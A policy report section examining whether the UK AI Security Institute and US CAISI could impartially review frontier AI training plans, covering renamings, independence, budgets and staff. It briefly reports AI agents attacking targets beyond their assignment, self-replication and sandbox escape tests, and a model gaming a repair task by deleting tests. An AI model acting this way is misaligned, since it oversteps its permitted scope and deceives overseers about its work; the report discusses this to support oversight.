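The February announcement did not mention loss of control, but ten days later Kyle (2025) raised it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. He cited a warning in the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Kyle wrote that the government could not ignore such risks. He added that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, and that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed.

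AISI's later work supports Kyle's account of loss of control. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers and keep running. That July it launched the Alignment Project, which started with about £15 million to fund research on making AI systems behave as people intend. AISI's 2026 simulation also tested the model's own behaviour, since Astra attacked targets outside its assignment.

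Some work on social harms also continued. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute still featured a large study, published in *Science*, of how AI models persuade people. Persuasion had appeared in the 2023 document both as a tool for malicious users and as a harm to society, so it fitted the new name more easily than bias did.

Critics worried about what AISI would no longer do. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes one who said the government had "explicitly cut out" bias and risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed. The objection has some force, because AISI tests frontier models before release and a programme that funds fairness research does not.

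The AI Now Institute, an American research group, made a different criticism in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. It saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning its attention to using frontier AI in defence. Kyle described the purpose more narrowly, as assessing the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced models. AISI's best-known published work since then has also been about dangers rather than military applications, although outsiders cannot see any work it does in secret.

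### CAISI before and after

The American institute also had a broad idea of safety at first. The strategic vision NIST published in May 2024 had two core principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science. The institute's early work included guidance on synthetic content, such as AI-generated abuse images and impersonations.

The US institute was already working on national security before it was renamed CAISI. CAISI now draws on other departments through a task force created in November 2024, seven months before the renaming. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* lists the task force's members as experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. They would test models on subjects including nuclear, chemical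 and biological security, cyberattacks and conventional military capabilities.

The months before the renaming were difficult for the institute's staff. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Axios reported that month that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. These are mostly recent hires with weaker job protection, and a young institute has many of them. NIST dismissed about 70 people across the agency in early March, but that figure does not show how many the institute lost.

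On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence he said that commercial AI would remain "secure to our national security standards". The next day, Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory and saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. The change lifted few restrictions on innovators, because the institute had never been able to impose a standard on anyone.

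The department made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research, and gave it these tasks:

- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and assess the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition
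- look for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems
- work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence officials on testing
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and help to ensure American dominance of international AI standards

CAISI was to concentrate its tests for national security risks on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Requiring risks to be "demonstrable" could make training plans harder to review. A tester can show that a finished model writes working exploits, but a reviewer with only a plan must argue from earlier models and from weaknesses in the developer's safeguards. Escape from a test environment might also have seemed too speculative to qualify in June 2025, but after the attack on Hugging Face a reviewer could point to a real case.

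### What the AI Action Plan added

In July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gave CAISI more work, some of it surprisingly close to the original institute's interests. The plan acknowledged that technologists have a poor understanding of how frontier models work internally and often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds ambitious military technology, lead a research programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The programme would cover interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to deliberate attack.

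All of this would help a reviewer of training plans, who needs to know whether monitors can detect a model's intentions and whether containment works. The White House had a different purpose, to let the armed forces use AI where lives are at stake. The two purposes overlap a good deal, because a general using a model and an engineer trying to contain it both need to predict what it will do.

CAISI's other assignments covered several areas:

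| Area | What CAISI was to do |
|---|---|
| American frontier models | Lead tests for national security risks, in partnership with developers |
| Chinese models | Test for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish results as appropriate |
| Foreign AI projects | Help to collect and share intelligence on those that matter for national security |
| Other federal agencies | Publish guidance on running their own tests, and hold meetings on testing at least twice a year |
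| AI companies' security | Help developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal insiders |
| Incidents | Help to ensure that incident response teams' standards and practices cover AI |

The plan also directed federal agencies, including CAISI, to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on testing frontier models but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, considered investment in interpretability, control and robustness central to the plan.

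CAISI moved quickly to evaluate Chinese models, publishing a report on DeepSeek's at the end of September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This was ordinary safety work that the institute could have done under its old name. But CAISI also ran a new kind of test, which measured how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives. Officials wanted a public measure of what Chinese models say, even though they had objected to government interest in what American models say.

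### The international network loses "safety" too

The institutes' shared network changed its name too, in December 2025. It had begun in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, chaired by the American institute. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Their mission statement committed them to a common technical understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations", and they started work on synthetic content, model testing and risk assessment.

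At a meeting in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's first publication of 2026 listed key practices and open questions for automated evaluations.

The two leading members describe the work differently. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". CAISI takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

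The narrower subject has both advantages and drawbacks for a reviewer of training plans. Automated tests need a model to run on, so they contribute little before training begins, while the earlier work on risk assessment might have grown into common standards for judging a plan. But reliable tests are essential once checkpoints exist. In the network's first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes found that small differences in method could change a model's results. Alder's run had to halt if a checkpoint scored above 65% on a set of hacking tasks. If one institute scored the checkpoint at 63% and another at 67%, training would stop only if the second institute's score were used.

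### Did the institutes abandon safety?

Whether the institutes abandoned safety depends largely on what "safety" means. Discrimination became a lower priority in both countries. Under the Action Plan, NIST was also to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general framework for managing AI risks. The priority given to biological weapons and cyberattacks fell very little. CAISI had already been renamed when it found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

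The two institutes diverged on loss of control. AISI has tested for it and funded research on how to prevent it. Lutnick did not mention it in the tasks he set for CAISI, and the Action Plan involves CAISI in research on control but does not assign it to test whether American models try to escape. CAISI's staff may run such tests anyway, since a model that breaks into computers without permission is a cybersecurity risk.

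Others thought little had changed except the name. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the American change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. That is a fair description of the tests, since the weapons and cyber work began before the renaming. It is less convincing about CAISI's duties abroad. If Parliament required American developers to submit their training plans for review in Britain, CAISI could end up arguing the American case against the law, even if its own scientists supported such reviews.

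A more favourable interpretation is that focusing on security gave both institutes political protection and access to classified information. CAISI survived under a president who had rescinded the executive order behind its predecessor, and NIST's 2026 agreements with developers support classified testing. But the link to the intelligence agencies predates the renaming, since the National Security Agency joined the task force in 2024. CAISI's survival also did not bring it much influence, judging by the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

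AISI's position looks stronger. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But the pledge came 20 months after the renaming and followed several security incidents involving AI models. Those incidents probably influenced the Treasury more than the word "security" did. The security framing may also hurt AISI. Once American officials treated new models as security assets, they had a reason to keep them from foreigners, as the White House's September request to OpenAI and Anthropic showed.

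### Which risks in a plan could each institute consider?

An institute that reviewed training plans would most readily assess risks already in its remit. AISI's current mission is very broad. The AI Security Institute's government page describes it as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". CAISI's published tasks are more specific and leave more risks uncovered.

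| Risk in the plan | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Only as a security problem or a research subject |
| AI-run AI research | Probably | Unclear |
| Social harms | Persuasion and crime, but not bias | Very few in American models |

Either institute could examine the 200,000 tasks in Alder's plan, ask why some of them teach the model to find security flaws, and inspect the sandbox. CAISI would have to describe the sandbox inspection as security work, which is reasonable, because containing a model and keeping out thieves require similar network protections. It would have more difficulty objecting that a training method might teach the model to deceive its operators, because until someone had observed the deception, a company could argue that the risk was not demonstrable.

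AI-run AI research means leaving models to design, run and interpret experiments that lead to better models. A plan like Alder's, which aims to improve a model's programming, could contribute to it directly. A reviewer might want to know whether the company would use the new model to prepare its next run, how much of that work people would check, and whether the next plan would reach the reviewer before the run started. The British government anticipated this danger in 2023, and the 2025 announcement does not exclude it. CAISI could measure such abilities when it compares American and foreign systems, but it is tasked with making that comparison in terms of competition, where a model that speeds up its maker's research counts as an advantage.

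Leaving out bias is awkward, because a review of the plan is a good time to catch some of it. Suppose a developer intends to train a model on millions of past hiring decisions. It can easily remove or rebalance those records before the run, but afterwards it must try to correct a model that has already learned from them. AISI's reviewer could ask whether the data would help a fraudster impersonate a job applicant. But if the reviewer noticed that the employers had rarely hired women, they would have to refer that concern to another part of government, which would probably not be allowed to see the plan.

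## Can a body inside a department that promotes AI review training impartially?

Such a body can probably measure a model honestly, but would find it much harder to recommend stopping a training run that its own minister had welcomed. There is no public evidence that a minister in either country has altered a test result. But in 2026, US officials removed CAISI's director, stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, and made the year's biggest decisions about frontier AI largely without it. Most of this pressure came from the White House, so moving CAISI out of a department that promotes AI would solve only part of the problem.

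### One minister, two jobs

The minister who receives a reviewer's advice is also accountable for how much AI companies invest and how fast the industry grows. If the reviewer recommends a delay, the minister immediately sees a postponed product or an idle data centre, but never sees an accident that the delay prevented.

Suppose that Alder, the developer in the invented submission, plans to announce a large data centre with the minister on Friday, and that on Wednesday its monitors miss several of the staged violations. The reviewer knows about the announcement and, even if nobody applies pressure, may ask for one more test instead of recommending a halt. The minister has a legitimate interest in avoiding needless delays, which are expensive. But the reviewer should put the technical finding in writing before anyone weighs it against the data centre.

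The Commerce Department's primary mission, as Transformer quotes it, is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". In July 2025 President Trump also gave it a programme to export complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. CAISI has taken on some of this work. In March, NIST (2026) listed the centre's five focus areas in this order: supporting AI adoption throughout the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Good testing could help with all five, but none of them includes advising an American company to delay a training run.

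In Britain, one press release in February 2025 announced both AISI's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A month earlier, the government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which called for a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030 and special zones for data centres. The plan recommended continued support for the institute and annual reports from regulators on how they had enabled growth through AI.

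Peter Kyle signed a memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025 that covered possible investment in British data centres and closer sharing of technical information with AISI. This is not improper, and it may help the testers, because a company that wants something from the department has a reason to cooperate. But it means the department deals with OpenAI as an investor, a supplier and the maker of a product that its own staff test.

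### The Atomic Energy Commission

People who worry about this arrangement usually cite the US Atomic Energy Commission. Congress created it in 1946 to run the country's nuclear programme, and in 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors. The commission then had to promote the new industry while licensing its reactors and protecting the public from them.

An early nuclear case resembles the review of a training plan. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental fast breeder reactor near Detroit. In June, the Atomic Energy Commission's own panel of safety experts reported that there was too little information to be confident that the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. The commission granted a construction permit in August anyway, reasoning that the companies could settle the safety questions before they needed an operating licence. It at first withheld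 the panel's report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by making the panel permanent by law and requiring it to report publicly on reactor applications. The reactor was built, and some of its fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

More evidence accumulated over the next decade. In 1965 researchers told the commission that an accident at one of the larger reactors then planned could be far worse than a 1957 study had estimated. The commission did not publish their work, which came out only in 1973. In 1971 a federal appeals court found that the commission's rules made "a mockery" of the law on environmental review. At public hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories questioned its assurances about emergency cooling systems.

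The Atomic Energy Commission had tried a partial remedy in 1961, when it gave the regulatory staff their own director, but the same commissioners still ran both regulation and development. Congress abolished the commission in a law that President Ford signed in October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety the following January, and another agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over development.

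The split didn't immediately change how the regulators behaved. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new agency. Many of its staff had come from the old agency.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split into three parts to handle leasing, safety and revenue separately.

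The national commission that investigated the spill concluded that the pursuit of revenue had long taken priority over safety. But it also blamed small budgets and a shortage of staff who understood deepwater drilling. The agency had approved BP's response plan for spills in the Gulf even though the plan listed walruses, which live in the Arctic, among the local wildlife. Either a conflict of interest or an overworked official who never read the plan could explain that approval.

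Even after the agency was divided, the Government Accountability Office found in 2016 that the new safety bureau's restructuring had failed to fix long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. The two cases are good evidence that a double role can weaken safety decisions, but they give little reason to think that separation alone will improve them.

### Where the comparison fails

Those two agencies could forbid something, but AISI and CAISI issue no licences, so a conflict of interest could not lead them to grant one too easily. It would have to affect their work in other ways, such as what they test, what they publish and how firmly they advise. The Pentagon's weapons testing office is a closer match, because it also sits in a department with an interest in the product and cannot stop it.

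| Body | What it or its department promotes | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Nuclear power | Construction permits and operating licences |
| Minerals Management Service | Offshore leasing and revenue | Drilling permits |
| Pentagon's operational test office | New weapons | Nothing |
| CAISI | American AI at home and abroad | Nothing |
| AISI | Investment and growth through AI | Nothing |

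Congress created the Pentagon's weapons testing office in 1983 and made its director answerable to the Defense Secretary and to Congress. The law requires the office to publish its annual reports online, but it has removed them from public view, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to compile a picture of the military's weaknesses from the reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier ordered cuts that removed about 74% of the office's staff and nearly 80% of its budget. A legal guarantee of independence therefore gives much less protection if the minister controls the budget and nobody enforces the duty to publish.

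The nuclear comparison would fit much better if either institute gained the power to approve training plans. Companies would then badly want its approval, and they would complain to its minister whenever it was slow to decide.

### CAISI's director and its missing web page

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He gave up Anthropic equity and moved across the country for the job, but was out after four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

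Officials and reporters have described Burns's departure differently. In Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a Commerce official said the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in an open dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons.

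Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took the job instead and resigned in July. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) quotes a Commerce spokesperson saying that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would become CAISI's acting director. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader. A reviewer of training plans must sometimes tell a powerful company to wait, which is harder for a director without a secure job.

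CAISI's May announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later disappeared from its website, though the testing continued. Transformer found no explanation from the Commerce Department. White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed Trump's executive order on frontier models, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

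### The halt to public assessments

The same report describes a more serious restriction, imposed in June about a week after Trump signed the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. When asked about this, a White House spokeswoman said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and the whole administration was working closely together.

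Some people in the government saw the order as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. Others were annoyed because they thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A presidential memorandum on national security, published that month, named security officials in its section on AI threats and left CAISI out.

This differs from how the Atomic Energy Commission went wrong. The officials who silenced CAISI wanted security to be given more weight, while David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow deployment. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, lobbied to protect the centre. Its support could be sincere, but a company might also prefer a familiar civilian tester to the National Security Agency.

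Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, defended CAISI's research in Budd (2026), *CAISI Letter*, arguing that more of it would strengthen America's competitive position by helping the people who build models and tests. Promotion and measurement often go together, because customers are more likely to buy a product that someone credible has tested. The two conflict when the tester finds something that should delay a sale.

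### Has publication resumed?

A body inside a department that promotes AI can be only partly impartial when it reviews training. CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July. The testers used 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's software and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. Leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models, with their system-level safeguards switched off, gained full control of the target, the most serious kind of attack, on 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

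The assessment reports an alarming finding about American models but does not name them, as Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Readers can't tell which company's model performed best or whether its safeguards deserve attention. They learn mainly that China is behind, which suits a department that is supposed to promote American technology. There may have been good security reasons for omitting the names, but a reviewer whose superiors let it publish only convenient results will look biased even if every number is correct.

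CAISI has also kept producing guidance. In October it worked with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The guidance directly addresses loss of control, including cases where an AI agent breaks its operator's rules without being told to. One practice, as described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, is to assess the risks before a training run and begin only when leadership is satisfied, which is close to a review of the training plan but is done by the company itself.

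Another piece of work appeared through a business partner, the data company Scale AI. Scale published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI, and used it to test roughly 30 frontier models. Many of the models recognised that a question might be dangerous and answered it anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale is not an ideal substitute for a government publisher because Meta, which makes its own frontier models, bought almost half of the company in 2025.

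The Associated Press therefore overstated slightly when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But there is no sign that CAISI has resumed publishing assessments of named American models. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August, so their original reason for the halt is now weaker. The White House cyber office also declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

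### Decisions made elsewhere

People outside CAISI made the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. Transformer, citing Politico, lists seven officials who weighed in on the White House's first response to Mythos. The list includes Cairncross, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House staff secretary, but nobody from CAISI.

The administration gave a security reason for its first threat of export controls. The White House told Axios it had learned that Anthropic had made Mythos available to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party (*They screwed us*, 2026). CAISI's tests of the model could have helped officials judge how much harm such an organisation might do with it, and whether the jailbreak reported at Amazon made the danger much worse, though they could not have settled whether the White House's claim was true.

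Personal relationships mattered a great deal in the episode. One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic and the government seemed to speak different languages. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later helped reopen communication after hearing Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A company whose training plan was under review would have good reason to fear a process that depended on such relationships, particularly if it had quarrelled with the president.

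In October the White House proposed that three senior CAISI officials report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the proposal to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Cairncross has since left his post, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is running the cyber office until the Senate confirms a successor, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. If the plan takes effect before then, the three CAISI officials could report to the director of national intelligence.

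### AISI's influence and its limits

AISI is also close to power, but it has kept more of its public voice. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and its current director, Henry de Zoete, once advised Rishi Sunak on AI. Transformer reported that in September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as AISI's interim director. These connections help AISI's warnings reach someone who can act on them.

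They also tie the institute to the government's commercial ambitions. In New York in September 2026, Andy Burnham proposed a leading role for AISI in AI regulation and safety. According to Business Standard, he presented the proposal as being as much about innovation as security, and talked of finding a "sweet spot" between the two. Making such trade-offs is a prime minister's job, and a technical reviewer should not pre-empt him by softening its findings.

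AISI's blunt reports on Astra and on its own tests suggest that it hasn't done so, at least in the cases that outsiders can see. It was more guarded in its early days, and in May 2024 it published results for five models identified only by colours.

AISI still cannot tell the public everything. Companies share secrets with it by agreement, and it would lose access if it revealed them. Publishing a detailed account of a new way to make a pathogen would be dangerous. British freedom of information law completely exempts material that GCHQ supplies. No law requires AISI to publish the rest, so ministers could halt its reports as quickly as American officials halted CAISI's.

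### Is a home in government an advantage?

NIST's defenders can point to its long tradition of measuring without regulating, which dates from its founding in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. The bureau's neutrality was tested directly in 1953, after it found that a battery additive called AD-X2 did nothing useful. The Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, sided with the manufacturer and forced out the bureau's director, Allen Astin, complaining that its scientists had ignored buyers' judgment of the product. Scientists protested, hundreds of the bureau's staff threatened to resign, and Weeks reinstated Astin. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences then confirmed the bureau's results.

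That history shows how a measuring body can survive inside a promotional department, but CAISI has less protection. Any competent laboratory could buy AD-X2 and repeat the tests, whereas very few people can test an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and nobody outside can check an assessment that officials won't publish. To make some of its measurements more robust, NIST introduced a platform in July 2026 that grades models on data their developers have not seen, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Even with perfect measurements, people would still have to decide how much risk to accept in a training run, and a promotional department would have the most influence over that decision.

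The Associated Press reported that some people welcome CAISI's move towards the White House because it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Their case is reasonable, since the officials who switched off two of Anthropic's models paid CAISI little attention while it sat several levels down in the Commerce Department. A separate agency might be even easier to ignore. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has influence because nobody may operate a commercial reactor without its licence, but an independent AI institute with no powers would have to rely on its reputation. It might also lose access to classified information and to colleagues in other departments who now talk to it.

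Being close to a decision helps a reviewer only if others can find out afterwards what it advised. The nuclear safety panel of 1956 was about as close to the decision as it could be, and the commission still overruled it. After Congress made the panel's reports public, anyone could see when the commission ignored its advice.

### Independent of whom?

A reviewer can be independent of industry without being independent of government, or the reverse. The White House could argue that removing Burns protected CAISI from a company, since he would have overseen tests of models from Anthropic, his former employer. That is a real concern, but he had already given up equity and could have left decisions about Anthropic to a deputy. His removal after four days, during a political dispute with Anthropic, gave his successor a clear reason not to upset the White House.

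Industry can influence a reviewer through access, jobs and information. Cooling-off periods and a legal right to documents would help limit that influence, wherever in government the institute was located.

A government can influence a reviewer, for or against a company, through the reviewer's budget, appointments and publications. A minister who wants a new data centre may press for a quick approval, while an administration that dislikes a company may look for a reason to delay its run. Moving CAISI to a security department would remove some of the commercial pressure, but it could increase secrecy and make it easier to treat a disfavoured company harshly. A reviewer would be better protected from both kinds of pressure if its director had a fixed term, it had to publish at least the conclusion of each review, and ministers had to put any decision to overrule it in writing. Neither AISI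 nor CAISI has any of these safeguards in law.

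## Do the institutes have the staff, money and computing for the work?

Neither institute appears to have enough suitable staff to review every large training run in advance. AISI could probably review a modest number each year by moving people from other work, but CAISI would have to give up much of its testing. Money is a smaller problem than hiring, because even a thorough review would cost far less than the run it examined. People who have run large training runs themselves are hard to recruit, especially on government pay.

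### Budgets and headcounts

In July 2026, Transformer reported that CAISI had about $15 million for the year and that AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Official figures largely support the funding comparison. In October 2025, DSIT allotted AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, which it described as enough "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The other $5 million was half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which mainly helps federal agencies replace old computer systems.

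Published comparisons differ because of the loan. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of the British budget in November. At $1.35 to the pound, £66 million is about $89 million, or almost six times the $15 million that includes the loan, while £60 million is about $81 million, or eight times the $10 million without it. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so one-eighth is probably the better guide to the present gap.

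Both governments have proposed to spend more. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million but did not state the period. If AISI spends it evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, its budget will be £100 million a year. NIST asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, which is $16 million more than its $11 million base. (*NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gave the total as $28 million.) Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, but in November AP still gave the allocation as $10 million a year.

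AISI also faces a reorganisation. Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband DSIT, AISI's parent department, and create a larger one that also covers business and trade. According to Computer Weekly, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that any such organisation would take 12 months to get going, which he equated to three generations of frontier models.

Staff numbers are less certain than budgets. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. CAISI has no published headcount. NIST's budget request lists 93 existing AI positions, but these cover all of NIST's AI work, not just CAISI's. CAISI's budget gives a rough upper limit on its staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, and adds 18% to the staffing bill for contracts and computing. On those assumptions, $15 million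 would pay for about 36 people and $10 million for about 24.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £60m in 2026/27 | $10m appropriated for fiscal 2026, plus about $5m from a loan |
| Proposed increase | £120m over an unstated period | To $27m in fiscal 2027 |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | No official figure; the budget could pay for roughly 24 to 36 people of all kinds |
| Pay for technical posts | £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025 adverts | $143,913 or $169,279 for new posts in the 2027 request |
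| Computing | Priority access to national research supercomputers | No published figure |

Neither institute appears to publish how many of its technical staff hold high-level security clearances. In its job adverts, AISI has asked for a basic check, preferred candidates who could pass a further one, and required stricter vetting for some posts. CAISI's agreements allow classified testing, which only cleared staff can do. American clearances normally require citizenship, which excludes many AI researchers. But a training plan is a trade secret rather than a state secret, so an uncleared specialist could review most of it unless it drew on classified knowledge of weapons.

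### The companies' advantage

The leading developers spend far more on computing than the institutes do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and developers have greatly expanded their data centres since then. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the AI Action Plan, of which only about $5.7 million would go to computing.

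The companies can also put far more people on a single model. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 credited about 280 people, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 had more than 3,000 authors. Those lists include people who worked on safety, infrastructure and products, so they overstate how many designed the training, but each is still several times CAISI's probable headcount.

Pay is a more serious obstacle. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, roughly nine times the highest salary in NIST's request. IFP recommends a typical technical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in 2025, and higher pay for senior researchers through special hiring powers. NIST budgeted less than $195,200 even for its senior technical posts.

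But a reviewer needs fewer resources than the developer, just as an auditor needs fewer than a bank. The developer must make thousands of decisions well enough to produce a working model, while the reviewer only has to find the few mistakes that would make the run dangerous. One person who knew to test name look-ups might have found the gap in OpenAI's network in September.

The same is true of computing. Isambard-AI, the largest supercomputer to which AISI was promised priority access, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and also serves universities and other users. If its chips ran at the speed assumed for Alder's, the invented developer in this report, a full copy of Alder's reinforcement learning run would occupy the whole machine for about 15 weeks. A copy at one-hundredth of the scale would take about a day. An experiment of that size could show whether a training task rewards cheating, although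 some problems might appear only in the full run.

Headcount can also make an institute look better prepared than it is. AISI's staff include people who fund outside research, work on criminal misuse and study how models persuade. They may be excellent at those jobs but unable to tell whether a sandbox is secure. A small team with the right experience could be more useful for reviewing training plans than a much larger one without it.

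### Which skills the institutes have

Testing finished models is the institutes' main strength. They employ specialists in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and they know how to elicit a model's best performance. Testing also needs fewer staff over time. IFP notes that a set of tests can run for many years before it needs a major update, so an institute can move the engineers who built it to other projects. A plan reviewer can reuse some tools for attacking sandboxes, but has to analyze each new training method or network design afresh.

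Containment is the part of plan review closest to what the institutes already do. Specialists who find weaknesses in software can also attack a sandbox, and the 34 new posts in NIST's request include two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. AISI can get help from the National Cyber Security Centre. But designing an experiment that stays inside a system takes different skills from attacking one, as AISI learned in July when agents in its own tests took unsanctioned actions on the internet.

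Fewer people have the experience to judge RL tasks. Suppose a model is trained to repair a program and earns a point if all the tests pass. The model might learn to delete the tests. An engineer who has watched this happen will ask whether the model can edit the test files and whether the scoring program checks for changes. Someone who has only evaluated finished models might think the task is a sensible programming exercise.

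Even a good reviewer can inspect only a sample of the tasks. If Alder's reviewer spends 20 minutes on each of 300 randomly chosen tasks, the work takes 100 hours. If none of the 300 is flawed, then by the statistical rule used for the staged violations, nearly 2,000 of Alder's 200,000 tasks could still be flawed, and any of those could teach the model to cheat.

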